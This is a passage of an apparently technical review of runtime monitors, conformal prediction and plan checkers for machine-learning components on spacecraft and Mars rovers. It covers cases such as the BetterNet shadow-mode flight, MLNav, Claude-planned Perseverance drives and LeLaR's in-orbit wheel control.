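A barrier filter cannot detect errors in the distance estimate it relies on. A watchdog estimates whether a learned component is still reliable, even when the spacecraft is far from any safety limit. For example, a satellite can be 200 metres from its target and within every limit while its vision network outputs a mirrored pose.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking the operating conditions, the input and the network itself. An aircraft's landing system can compare the aircraft's position with the approach path engineers specified, compare an image's brightness with that of the training images, or look for unusual values inside the network. These checks can disagree, because an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of error. A network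 may perform well with a new kind of cloud behind a satellite, yet misplace an antenna in an image much like its training images.

### Warning signals

One common signal is the distance between a new input and the training data. Engineers often measure it using features, the numbers in one of the network's inner layers, because two images of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel. The Mahalanobis distance is

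$$D=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of features for the new input and $\mu$ is their average over the training data. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input with both features 1.5 above average has a distance of about 1.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, although each value is ordinary by itself.

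*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) applies this distance to written commands for a spacecraft. One test command was to collide with the target, and the system had no planned behaviour for that command.

Distance from the training data is often a weak predictor of failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared five out-of-distribution detectors on a robot-control network that failed in about 60 percent of its attempts. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes they identified correctly) was 54 to 64 percent on familiar tasks and 55 to 70 percent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

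Disagreement among several networks is another sign that an input is outside the tested range. Engineers can train five networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The networks usually agree on inputs similar to their training data and often disagree on unfamiliar ones. But if all five were trained on images without glare, they may all make the same mistake when glare hides an edge.

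A single network can also produce a range of answers. Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, trained a network to predict what a capsule's sensors would record next as it approached a simulated space station. Random numbers in the calculation make each prediction different, and a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar situation. They set an alarm threshold using 25 normal approaches, then added a second capsule that had never appeared in training. The method classified 98 percent of approaches correctly. Only 20 approaches included the extra capsule, so even if the method detected all 20, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of missed detections would be 14 percent. That bound would apply only to this kind of surprise.

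An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild the training images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. However, a nearly black image may be easy to rebuild even though nobody could find a satellite's pose in it. *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (2021) trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar images that an autoencoder missed. This improved the results but added another learned component that needs testing.

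Consistency checks compare a network's output with physics or a second sensor. If a vision network puts a target 10 metres away and one second later puts it 14 metres away, the target would have to be moving at 4 metres per second relative to the camera, which is impossible for two satellites that were drifting slowly. These checks need no examples of strange images, but they can miss an error that grows slowly. They also may not show which source is wrong, as with Hakuto-R.

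### Setting the threshold

Most of these signals produce a score, and engineers must choose the score at which the watchdog raises an alarm. They can run the watchdog on normal data that it did not train on and pick a threshold that, for example, 2 percent of the scores exceed. *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (2020) plots the trade-off, in which a higher threshold accepts more good images but also more bad ones.

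False alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a vision network makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000. The table compares two alarm thresholds over 100,000 images.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous images flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Dangerous images missed | 5 | 30 |
| Good images flagged, out of 99,900 | 1,998 | 100 |
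| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 41% |

At one image per second, the low threshold causes a false alarm about every 50 seconds. If each alarm ended the docking attempt, the satellite would almost never dock. But if an alarm only makes the navigation software ignore one image, the satellite can easily tolerate that rate. Moving from the high threshold to the low one prevents 25 misses but adds 1,898 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 76 times as much harm as a false alarm.

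Measuring the watchdog's miss rate becomes harder as the network improves, because there are fewer errors to test the watchdog on. Church and Nikolian's best pose estimator failed on only 13 of 9,531 laboratory photographs. Even if a watchdog flagged all 13, its true miss rate for such failures could be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Engineers can produce more failures by adding fog or blur to images, but these failures may differ from those in flight.

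### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, applied it to a network that locates 11 points on the Tango satellite:

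1. Run the network on $n$ labelled images that it did not train on. These are the calibration images.
2. For each point in an image, multiply the error in pixels by the network's confidence. The largest of the 11 results is the image's score, so a confident mistake scores highest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\tau$. With 99 images and an $\alpha$ of 10 percent, this is the 90th score.
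4. In a new image, draw a circle around each marked point, with a radius of $\tau$ divided by the network's confidence. The answer is every pose that would place all 11 points inside their circles.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 99 calibration images, the new score has 100 possible places, and the set contains the true pose if the score takes one of the lowest 90. In general, when no two scores are equal,

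$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{true pose is in the set})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This probability is called coverage. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its circles will be larger. Large circles mean the estimate is vague, and if no pose fits all of them, the estimate is unreliable. But the guarantee holds only on average over all images. If one image in ten had glare, a system with 90 percent coverage could be wrong on every image with glare and right on all the rest.

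The guarantee weakens when flight images differ from the calibration images. If $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of their scores, coverage can fall to $1-\alpha-\delta$. In a silent failure, the system gives a set of poses that looks valid but leaves out the true one. Chenni and colleagues measured the loss of coverage against a 90 percent target by calibrating on synthetic images and testing on the SPEED+ laboratory photographs. They then used an image-translation network to make the calibration images look like the photographs, and recalibrated.

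| Test photographs | Calibration images | True pose in the set | No pose fits | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

With synthetic calibration and a target of 70 percent, coverage fell to 10.4 percent on lightbox and 1.5 percent on sunlamp. A mission team would not notice this from the system's output, because checking coverage requires the true poses.

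Translation restored the coverage, but the answers became less precise. In Chenni and colleagues' two example photographs for the 90 percent target, the radius of the typical circle grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation network had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the same laboratory sets, an advantage that a real mission may lack. Chenni and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not a guarantee for other satellites or lighting. Successive images from one approach also resemble each other, which breaks the assumption behind the ranking argument even when the lighting matches.

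### The BetterNet flight result

Hobbs and colleagues tested a watchdog called BetterNet on the 2026 flight in which a network pointed a small satellite's sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports that the watchdog ran in shadow mode, so it could not switch the network off.

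BetterNet is a statistical model that predicts the steering network's later performance from the network's internal values. The team fitted it on the ground, using medium-fidelity simulations of the satellite. In flight, it estimated the probability that the network would meet both pointing requirements. It also calculated an outlier score, which rises when conditions differ from the simulations. The estimate is less trustworthy when this score is high.

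The predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its assigned direction but stayed far enough from the Sun. The outlier score remained low throughout. Hobbs and colleagues take this to mean that the situation resembled the simulations.

This result is encouraging because a model fitted only on simulations gave a useful signal on real flight data almost six minutes before the requirement was missed. A practical warning would have come somewhat later, when the prediction fell below an alarm threshold. The low outlier score was plausible because the simulated motion closely matched the flight.

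One event is very little evidence of how often BetterNet would be right. A watchdog that catches only 5 percent of missed requirements has a 5 percent chance of catching any single one, so this success rules out only catch rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Measuring how often it raises false alarms would take many more hours of normal flight. The flight included no unfamiliar situation, so it did not show whether the outlier score would rise in one.

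The missed requirement was also not clearly a failure of the network, which was correctly turning the sensor away from the Sun. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the assigned direction, no orientation can satisfy both requirements. Engineers can calculate the Sun's position long in advance, so a simple geometric formula might have predicted the conflict as well as BetterNet did. Comparing BetterNet with such a formula would show how much the values inside the network improve the prediction. A harder test would be to predict a loss of performance that has a less obvious cause, such as a worn reaction wheel.

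### From a warning to a safe action

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) suggests that a robot that detects an unfamiliar input can enter a fail-safe mode or hand control to a person. Handing over control is rarely possible in space, and a warning may come too late for a fail-safe mode to help. Ingenuity, for example, was already in the air when its navigation began to fail.

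*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by planning the fallback before the warning. At every step, the planner chooses a command that leaves a fallback available, one that uses only measurements that do not depend on the learned vision system. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it could not safely land. It slowed down until it had found a plan for landing on the far side if its vision failed. A drone that planned its fallback only after the failure crash-landed on the road.

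Researchers tested a safety monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, but rain, snow or darkness could make its estimates unreliable. The monitor braked the aircraft to a stop when an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with 100 runs, using a form of conformal prediction, and tested it on 900 more. With an allowed risk of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

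The probability of missing a vision failure is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1}+\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is a risk level that the engineers choose, $m$ is the number of vision failures in the calibration runs and $\delta$ is the total variation distance between calibration and use. Even with no such difference, keeping the total at 5 percent without an alarm that always sounds takes at least 20 recorded failures, and 1 percent takes at least 100. An aircraft team might collect these in a simulator or during slow trials. A spacecraft team would probably have to rely on simulated failures, and $\delta$ would then be unknown.

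### Can engineers test for surprises?

The main objection to watchdogs is that engineers test them only on conditions they have thought of. Dario and colleagues used brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, Eddy and colleagues used an extra capsule, and Sinha and colleagues used bad weather and darkness. Good results on these tests do not show that a watchdog would detect a cracked lens or an unfamiliar kind of dust. Sinha and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every failure, and cite a proof that in several settings no method can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

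Engineers can measure a watchdog's false alarms on normal data, but not how many surprises it will miss. This limit remains even if, as supporters can argue, the watchdog needs a model only of normal conditions and engineers do not have to list every surprise. Keeping some kinds of surprise out of development and using them only for the final test gives better evidence, as with Eddy and colleagues' extra capsule, but the test still covers only surprises that someone thought of.

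Consistency checks are a stronger safeguard because they detect the effect of an error instead of its cause. If a radar measures 50 metres and the camera system estimates 80, the disagreement reveals a problem whether dust, glare or a damaged chip caused it. This works only if the same fault does not affect both measurements, and many small satellites carry only a camera.

Engineers can also design a mission so that false alarms do little harm, which lets them set a low alarm threshold and catch more of the conditions they failed to anticipate. A satellite inspecting another from a safe orbit can back away and try again, so a monitor is worth having even if its miss rate is unknown. A Europa lander would have no local images for calibration and nowhere to wait after an alarm, so its designers would have little reason to count on a monitor to make learned vision safe.

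## Checking a rover's plan before it drives

Engineers can use a network without knowing how often it is wrong if a conventional program checks each output before the machine acts on it. On a rover, the network proposes a route and the checker accepts or rejects it, so most bad proposals only waste time. This check covers a whole stretch of driving before the rover moves, whereas a filter on thruster commands corrects a movement as it happens.

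The design makes sense only where checking an answer is easier than finding one and engineers can write down what makes an answer acceptable. Rover routes meet both conditions fairly well. Finding a way through a boulder field is hard, but a program can use a terrain map to calculate whether a given path would tilt the rover too far or scrape its underside.

### How Perseverance chooses a path

Perseverance's automatic navigation system, AutoNav, is conventional software. Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, describe how its path planner, ENav, works:

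1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground ahead, and the software turns the images into a height map.
2. The planner considers 1,694 possible paths, each about 6 metres long. A path consists of one of 14 turns on the spot, then one of 11 curves, then another of 11 curves.
3. It ranks the paths by the estimated time to the goal, with a penalty for rough ground.
4. Starting at the top of the list, it runs a safety check every 25 centimetres along each path, which makes 24 checks per path.
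5. It stops when it has found a safe path and made at least 275 checks, then chooses the best path it has checked.

Many planners enlarge every obstacle on the map by the size of the rover and then treat the rover as a point. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) calls this safe but often too conservative, because it forbids the rover from straddling even a rock low enough to pass under its body. The paper's alternative, ACE, is the safety check that ENav uses. It uses the ground under each wheel to calculate how the suspension would bend, how far the rover would tilt and how much clearance its body would have. If the wheels could rest at several heights, ACE assumes the worst combination. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* says the rover flags hazards such as a wheel drop of more than 35 centimetres or ground that comes too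 close to its belly.

Strict limits can also stop a rover from driving where it safely could. When Perseverance landed, its software allowed a tilt of at most 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test version of Curiosity performed in pure sand. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026) that this limit was enough for nearly all driving in the first three years. But in spring 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out automatic driving for two months.

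JPL then relaxed some limits after testing the changes in random simulations. Its test rover on Earth was missing several motors, so the team could not finish testing the new driving software before Perseverance began using it in August 2025. JPL kept the new functions switched off until they had passed their tests. This was sensible, because a mistake in the checker can endanger the rover even when the proposed path is good.

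By December 2025, Perseverance had driven almost 32 kilometres in the mode that detects hazards and steers around them. Maimone and colleagues say that over 90 percent of its driving was autonomous, but by their breakdown, it drove only 75 percent of the distance in this mode. It drove another 23 percent in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth.

### MLNav, a network that orders the list

ENav spends most of its computing time on safety checks. Each check takes about 12 milliseconds on a processor like the rover's, and checking all 1,694 paths in full would take about eight minutes. MLNav uses a neural network to put the paths most likely to pass these checks at the top of the list.

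The network takes the height map and estimates the probability of a collision at every point. It makes eight estimates per point, for headings 45 degrees apart, because a rover may be able to cross a rock in one direction but not in another. The planner then ranks each path $\xi$ by

$$C(\xi)=\alpha\,C_{\text{goal}}(\xi)+\beta\,C_{\text{net}}(\xi)$$

Here $C_{\text{goal}}$ is ENav's original score for time and roughness, $C_{\text{net}}$ is the collision cost the network predicts along the path, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. ACE checks the paths in the new order, and the rover can drive only a path that passes. If the network's estimates are useless, the rover may take longer to find a path or find none, but ACE's limits still apply.

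Daftry and colleagues trained the network on height maps from simulated landscapes, using ACE's results as the correct answers. The network was 95.1 percent accurate on maps kept out of training. They then compared MLNav with ENav on 1,500 new simulated landscapes. They classed terrain as gentle if it sloped less than 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7 percent of the ground.

| Terrain | Minimum of 275 checks? | Average checks, ENav | Average checks, MLNav | Reached goal, ENav | Reached goal, MLNav |
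|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | No | 74 | 39 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Difficult | No | 216 | 90 | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Difficult | Yes | 377 | 283 | 69.9% | 72.5% |

When neither planner had to run a minimum number of checks, the network roughly halved the number of checks but hardly changed how often the rover reached its goal. With a more varied set of paths, MLNav reached the goal in 78.8 percent of difficult runs. Daftry and colleagues did not test ENav with that set, so the varied paths may explain part of this result.

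In the failed runs, the rover either ran out of time or found no path, and it never broke a safety limit. Daftry and colleagues call this their most significant result. The design should produce it, since ACE had to approve every path.

They also recreated parts of two real Perseverance drives in the simulator. ENav made 284 and 271 checks per planning cycle, while MLNav made about 43 and 28. The paper presents this as a tenfold reduction, but MLNav ran without the 275-check minimum and ENav apparently ran with it, so much of the difference probably came from removing the minimum. The estimated saving of 3.4 seconds per cycle on difficult terrain also depends on this mismatch. Without the minimum for either planner, the saving is about 1.5 seconds, minus the time the network takes to run, which was an eighth of a second on a much more powerful computer than the rover's.

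The minimum also has a safety purpose. A path can pass ACE with little margin, and comparing several paths makes the rover less likely to choose one that does. Without the minimum, the rover takes the first path that passes, so the network's ranking affects how close the rover comes to its limits.

MLNav does not appear to have flown. Daftry and colleagues planned a demonstration with a rover on Earth, and Maimone and colleagues do not mention MLNav in their account of Perseverance's driving and software updates up to December 2025.

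### The drives of December 2025

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints proposed by Anthropic's AI model Claude. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover takes up new instructions.

Claude worked from orbital photographs and slope maps. According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, JPL also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format made for Mars rovers. It built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its work.

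JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the data a spacecraft reports about itself, such as motor currents and wheel positions. JPL says this was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted hazards along the route, which is a stronger claim because those hazards would have to be in its terrain model. The number of variables is a poor measure of how thorough the test was, because one simulated drive can produce a huge number of readings while testing only one kind of ground.

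Engineers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In one place, photographs taken from the ground showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Claude had not seen these photographs, which qualifies JPL's statement that Claude used the same images and data as human planners. Those planners normally use pictures from the rover as well as from orbit.

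JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners. But NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the mission's drivers used the rover's own pictures to set the first short stretch of the 10 December drive. The self-driving software could choose paths only inside marked "keep-in zones". JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing possible paths on its own height map as it drove.

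The drives show that this combination of AI planner, engineers and onboard navigation can work. They are much weaker evidence about Claude's waypoints, because the engineers could correct a poor waypoint and the rover could steer around a rock that Claude had missed. Even for the whole system, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A more informative test would be to have Claude and human planners plan the same routes separately, and to count the serious errors in each plan before anyone corrects it.

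Anthropic says JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but gives no measurements. JPL does not seem to have published a technical paper on the drives, and there are no clear reports of a third drive by mid-October 2026. Clubic's August 2026 article *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* mentions only the two drives in December.

### When planner and checker make the same mistake

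The proposer's quality would not affect safety if the checker rejected every unsafe route. Real checkers miss some. Suppose a share $q$ of proposed routes is unsafe, and the checker passes a share $m$ of the unsafe routes and a share $s$ of the safe ones. The probability that an approved route is unsafe is then

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)s}$$

If the checker approves 1 percent of unsafe routes and 90 percent of safe ones, and 10 percent of the proposed routes are unsafe, about 0.1 percent of approved routes are unsafe. That share rises to about 9 percent if 90 percent of the proposed routes are unsafe.

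Errors shared by the planner and the checker increase $m$. If both use the same map and a boulder is missing from it, the planner may send the rover towards the boulder and the checker will approve the route. If $m$ were 50 percent and a tenth of the proposed routes were unsafe, almost 6 percent of approved routes would be unsafe.

Orbital maps miss some rocks. In 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. Clubic reports that the rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, avoiding rocks that did not appear in the orbital images. An orbital map that JPL sent to the rover in December 2025 had pixels 50 centimetres wide, so a rock big enough to cause a 35-centimetre wheel drop could fit inside one pixel. The rover's cameras are a valuable second check because they provide new information about the ground.

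To follow a route planned on an orbital map, a rover also needs its position on that map. In February 2026, Perseverance found its position by matching its own photographs to the orbital map. It used a fast processor whose memory had developed faults, so the software accepted a position only if two runs agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. Maimone and colleagues report that the first attempt failed and the next two gave identical, valid results. Repeating the calculation can reveal random memory errors, but not an error in the map that both runs use.

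The checker's rules don't cover some visible hazards. Early in Curiosity's mission, small, sharp rocks made holes in its wheels. NASA quotes Trosper as saying that the rover's AutoNav "didn't avoid those". A network trained to predict that checker's answers would also have learned to ignore these rocks.

### Soil that looks firm

In spring 2009, NASA's Spirit rover broke through a crust that looked like firm ground and got stuck in the sand beneath it. One of Spirit's six wheels had stopped working three years earlier, which made escape harder. Engineers practised with test rovers on Earth for months, but NASA gave up trying to free Spirit in January 2010.

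Spirit's entrapment, which Anthropic cites to show why rover routes need careful planning, also illustrates a hazard that the checks on Claude's route could have missed. Orbital photographs do not show what lies under a crust, and a height map records only the shape of the surface. A flat crust would pass ACE's checks of wheel placement, clearance and tilt, and a digital twin that modelled it as firm ground would predict a normal drive. MLNav's network learned from ACE, so a pass from it would add no evidence about the soil. A terrain classifier could also mistake the crust for firm ground.

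Perseverance had a milder version of this problem in autumn 2024, on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. Planners expected an easy climb because the ground looked much like soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that the wheels got very little grip, and many drives stopped early. The rover eventually reached the top after the team sent it to rockier ground, and driving backwards and across the slope also helped. At another sandy site, slip exceeded 94 percent and the team gave up on reaching the target.

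Measurements during the drives revealed the weak soil that planning had missed. Perseverance measures slip by comparing how far its wheels should have carried it with how far its cameras show it moved. The comparison reveals the effect of soft soil directly, but only once the rover is on it, so the slip limit has to stop the rover before it digs in.

The measurement also needs visible details to track. Late in 2024, one bland 75-metre stretch caused 34 tracking failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025. For the third drive across it, the planners switched off the normal response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They did this because the ground was firm and, according to the design specification, the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels through 20 metres without moving forward. On ground like the crust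 that trapped Spirit, they could have been wrong to judge the surface firm.

Learning from the rover's own driving might give earlier warnings. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) matches Perseverance's wheel tracks to photographs taken before it crossed the ground, then trains a network to relate the ground's appearance to how the rover and its suspension responded. In a test on Earth, a planner combined the network's scores with a conventional obstacle map and steered a rover around large rocks. The ground was mostly flat, so the test showed little about whether the network could recognise soft soil. Until there is better evidence, it would be safest to use such scores only to rule out additional paths, never to approve ones that fail the geometric check.

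### Time to reject a plan

A rover on stable ground can reject all 1,694 paths and stop. People on Earth can then examine new pictures, simulate another route and send it the next day. At Summerland Trail this took more than three weeks, but the rover survived.

A lander 50 metres above the ground and descending at 2 metres per second will touch down in 25 seconds, which is enough time for about 2,000 checks of 12 milliseconds each. Unless it has enough fuel to climb away, it will come down even if every site fails, so its checker must choose the least dangerous one. Schiaparelli's software was in a similar position when it accepted the suspect radar data.

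Engineers could do some of the checking before the descent by marking acceptable landing zones on orbital images, like Perseverance's keep-in zones, and letting a network propose sites only inside them. The lander would still have to find small rocks in the last seconds. A Europa lander would have no close-up images to plan from, so it would have to do almost all of the checking in those seconds.

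## From the flight computer to limited control in orbit

A rover can wait while a program checks its route, but a steering network may have to issue a new command every second. Engineers therefore bring such a network to flight in stages. They first replace parts of the simulation with real hardware, then connect the network to a real spacecraft without letting it act, and finally give it control briefly, under conditions where it can do little harm.

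| Stage | What is real for the first time | Faults that can appear for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-in-the-loop | The flight processor and its messages | Late commands, wrong message formats |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control board, sensors or motors | A wheel that ignores small commands |
| Shadow mode | The spacecraft in orbit and its live data | Readings unlike the simulated ones |
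| Limited control | The effect of the network's commands on the spacecraft | Errors that grow as the spacecraft responds |

### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the network runs on the flight processor while a second computer simulates the rest of the spacecraft. The simulator sends sensor readings in the format used in flight, the processor returns a command, and the simulator calculates how the spacecraft moves, then sends the next readings.

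This test can expose commands that are correct but late. The processor on InnoCube, the small satellite in the LeLaR project, runs at only 40 megahertz, and Djebko and colleagues report that it takes about 38 milliseconds to run their steering network. That is fast enough for one command a second. If the satellite needed 50 a second, the processor would have only 20 milliseconds for each and the commands would be late, even though the same network would work in simulation on a desktop computer.

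A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real sensors, control boards or motors. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the flight processor sent its commands to a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels. The simulator calculated the satellite's motion from the board's readings. Such a test can reveal a wheel that turns the wrong way or a board that rejects a command. But the wheels were not turning a real satellite, and the team did not measure their torque, so a wheel weaker than its model could have passed the test.

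Hobbs and colleagues also recommend tests with human operators, who can practise setting safety limits and taking control back from the software. An operator who misunderstands when the network is in control can cause an accident even if the network works as designed.

### Live data without control

In shadow mode, the network receives readings from the real spacecraft in orbit for the first time. Engineers record its commands while other software or an operator flies the spacecraft. Whitney and Melville describe a team that discovered in shadow mode that wheel speeds were in the wrong columns of its network's input. Simulation could not have revealed that mistake because the simulator supplied the data in the expected order.

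Shadow mode is much worse at showing where the network's commands would lead. As with recorded data, the readings do not react to those commands, so the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. Engineers can replay the commands in a simulator, but then they depend on the simulator again.

Engineers can also run safety mechanisms in shadow mode. If a filter would have changed a command after 600 seconds, the record correctly shows when it would have stepped in. From then on, the satellite follows the unchanged command, so the record no longer shows the flight an active filter would have produced. Shadow mode can therefore measure needless interventions fairly well during safe flight, but it cannot show whether an intervention would have worked.

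### The US CubeSat flight

AFRL announced on 28 July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a satellite in orbit. The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, built from six standard 10-centimetre cubic units. The network pointed a sensor while keeping it away from the Sun. The sensor's assigned direction turned as the satellite orbited, so the Sun moved relative to that direction and the network had to keep adjusting.

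The network chose attitude waypoints, which are orientations for the satellite to turn to next, and the satellite's ordinary control system operated the reaction wheels to make each turn. The network therefore did not have to learn how to start and stop the rotation, but a bad waypoint could still point the sensor at the Sun or the solar panels away from it.

This arrangement also limits what a guardrail, the team's name for a run-time safety mechanism, can do. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a guardrail at the waypoint level can adjust the request or switch to a backup, but it cannot directly limit torque or turning speed and tends to intervene more often than necessary. A guardrail with access to the wheel commands could correct them more precisely.

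The team ran thousands of simple simulations before the flight, but it was the ten processor tests that exposed two problems:

- The software calculated some of the attitude waypoints incorrectly.
- The network sent new waypoints too often, so the satellite did not have time to settle after one turn before starting the next.

Neither problem necessarily came from the processor. The team had already tested the network with a model of the satellite in Basilisk, the simulator it also used for the processor tests, so the faults either were in the code the team added to run the network on the satellite or had gone unnoticed earlier. In either case, testing the complete software chain was useful, because a satellite that never settles could have wasted a rare flight opportunity.

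Hobbs and colleagues now recommend doing most of the design work in simple simulations, using processor tests to check timing and connections, and saving hardware tests for risky situations or the final design. This is a sensible use of expensive equipment, but the hardware tests will not be a random sample of mission conditions, so even a long run of successes would not give a failure rate for the mission.

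The team did not inject hardware faults, such as a stopped wheel or false sensor readings, so the eight hardware tests show little about how the network would behave if a part failed. This omission was significant because LeLaR's wheels later had problems in orbit.

Operators uploaded the network to the satellite. AFRL says the network then steered the satellite to its objective within a single orbit, without human intervention. Simulations closely matched this flight, but they started from the satellite's actual initial state, which the team knew only afterwards. A harder test would have been to simulate many likely starting states before launch, publish the range of results and check whether the flight stayed within it.

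The network had real control during the flight, but the guardrails, like the BetterNet watchdog, ran in shadow mode and could not protect the satellite. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results for a later paper because a full analysis would have been too long. Until then, the flight provides much weaker evidence for the protection that a riskier mission would need than for the steering network. AFRL describes the foundational capabilities of neural network control as "now proven in orbit", which is too strong a conclusion from this flight.

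### LeLaR takes control of the wheels

The German LeLaR project gave its network more direct control. The network set the torque of InnoCube's three reaction wheels once a second, with no conventional controller in between. Djebko and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation. The network's 39 inputs included the last two measurements of the satellite's orientation error and wheel speeds, and the last command, so it could respond to how the satellite had just reacted.

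The original design also had a second network for the magnetorquers, coils that turn a satellite by pushing against Earth's magnetic field. This network was meant to keep the wheels out of a range of low speeds in which InnoCube measures and controls them poorly. Doing this takes more than 2,000 seconds, but at first the team could run experiments only during a pass over the ground station, which is much shorter. They therefore tested the wheel network alone.

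On 30 October 2025, InnoCube was tumbling at about 3 degrees per second and pointing about 149 degrees away from its target when the network took over. The network brought the error on every axis below 1 degree in 114 seconds. The error stayed below 0.7 degrees for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre.

Djebko and colleagues made the test safer by limiting what the network could do. They capped the wheels' torque at about 15 percent of its maximum and also capped their speed. If the wheel and the satellite both start at rest, the satellite's fastest possible rate of turn is

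$$\omega_{\text{satellite}}=\frac{J\,\Omega_{\max}}{I}$$

where $J$ is the wheel's moment of inertia, $\Omega_{\max}$ is its speed limit and $I$ is the satellite's moment of inertia. The satellite is a long box, so it is much easier to spin about its long axis. With the published values, the limits work out as follows:

| Limit on the wheels | Fastest turn about a short axis | Fastest turn about the long axis |
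|---|---|---|
| Full rated momentum | 40° per second | 174° per second |
| First flight: 1,000 rpm, or 500 rpm for the long axis | 8° per second | 17° per second |
| Later flights: 1,500 rpm, or 700 rpm for the long axis | 12° per second | 24° per second |

The team did not want the satellite to turn faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, because that could strain its flexible antennas and weaken its radio link. On the first flight, the wheel limits would have prevented this if the satellite started at rest, whatever the network commanded. Under the later limits, a runaway wheel could have spun the satellite too fast about its long axis. The team's safety cage therefore had a separate monitor that would switch the network off and leave the satellite idle if it reached 20 degrees per second. No experiment triggered the safety cage, so LeLaR did not test an intervention in orbit.

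The team also limited experiments to 15 minutes once the satellite could run a list of commands without an operator watching. This protected the battery and kept any undetected fault from continuing for hours.

### Retraining after launch

The team introduced the 20-degree limit only after InnoCube was in orbit. The network that flew in October had trained without it and might have turned the satellite too fast on the way to a distant target. The cage would then have switched the network off partway through the turn.

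Djebko and colleagues retrained the network on the ground for another billion simulated time steps. The new reward penalised turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the safety limit. It also penalised sudden changes in the wheel commands, to stop the network from meeting the speed limit by switching rapidly between extreme torques. The team then uploaded the new version as a file of about 105 kilobytes. InnoCube can store several such files, so operators can change networks without replacing the rest of the flight software.

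Hobbs and colleagues expect later missions to train networks continuously on the ground with new data and send regular updates to the spacecraft. This would let engineers respond to changes such as a worn wheel, but each update creates a new network that needs testing. For example, LeLaR's October flight tested only the old network, and the evidence for the retrained one comes from the December flights.

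### Thirteen turns in December

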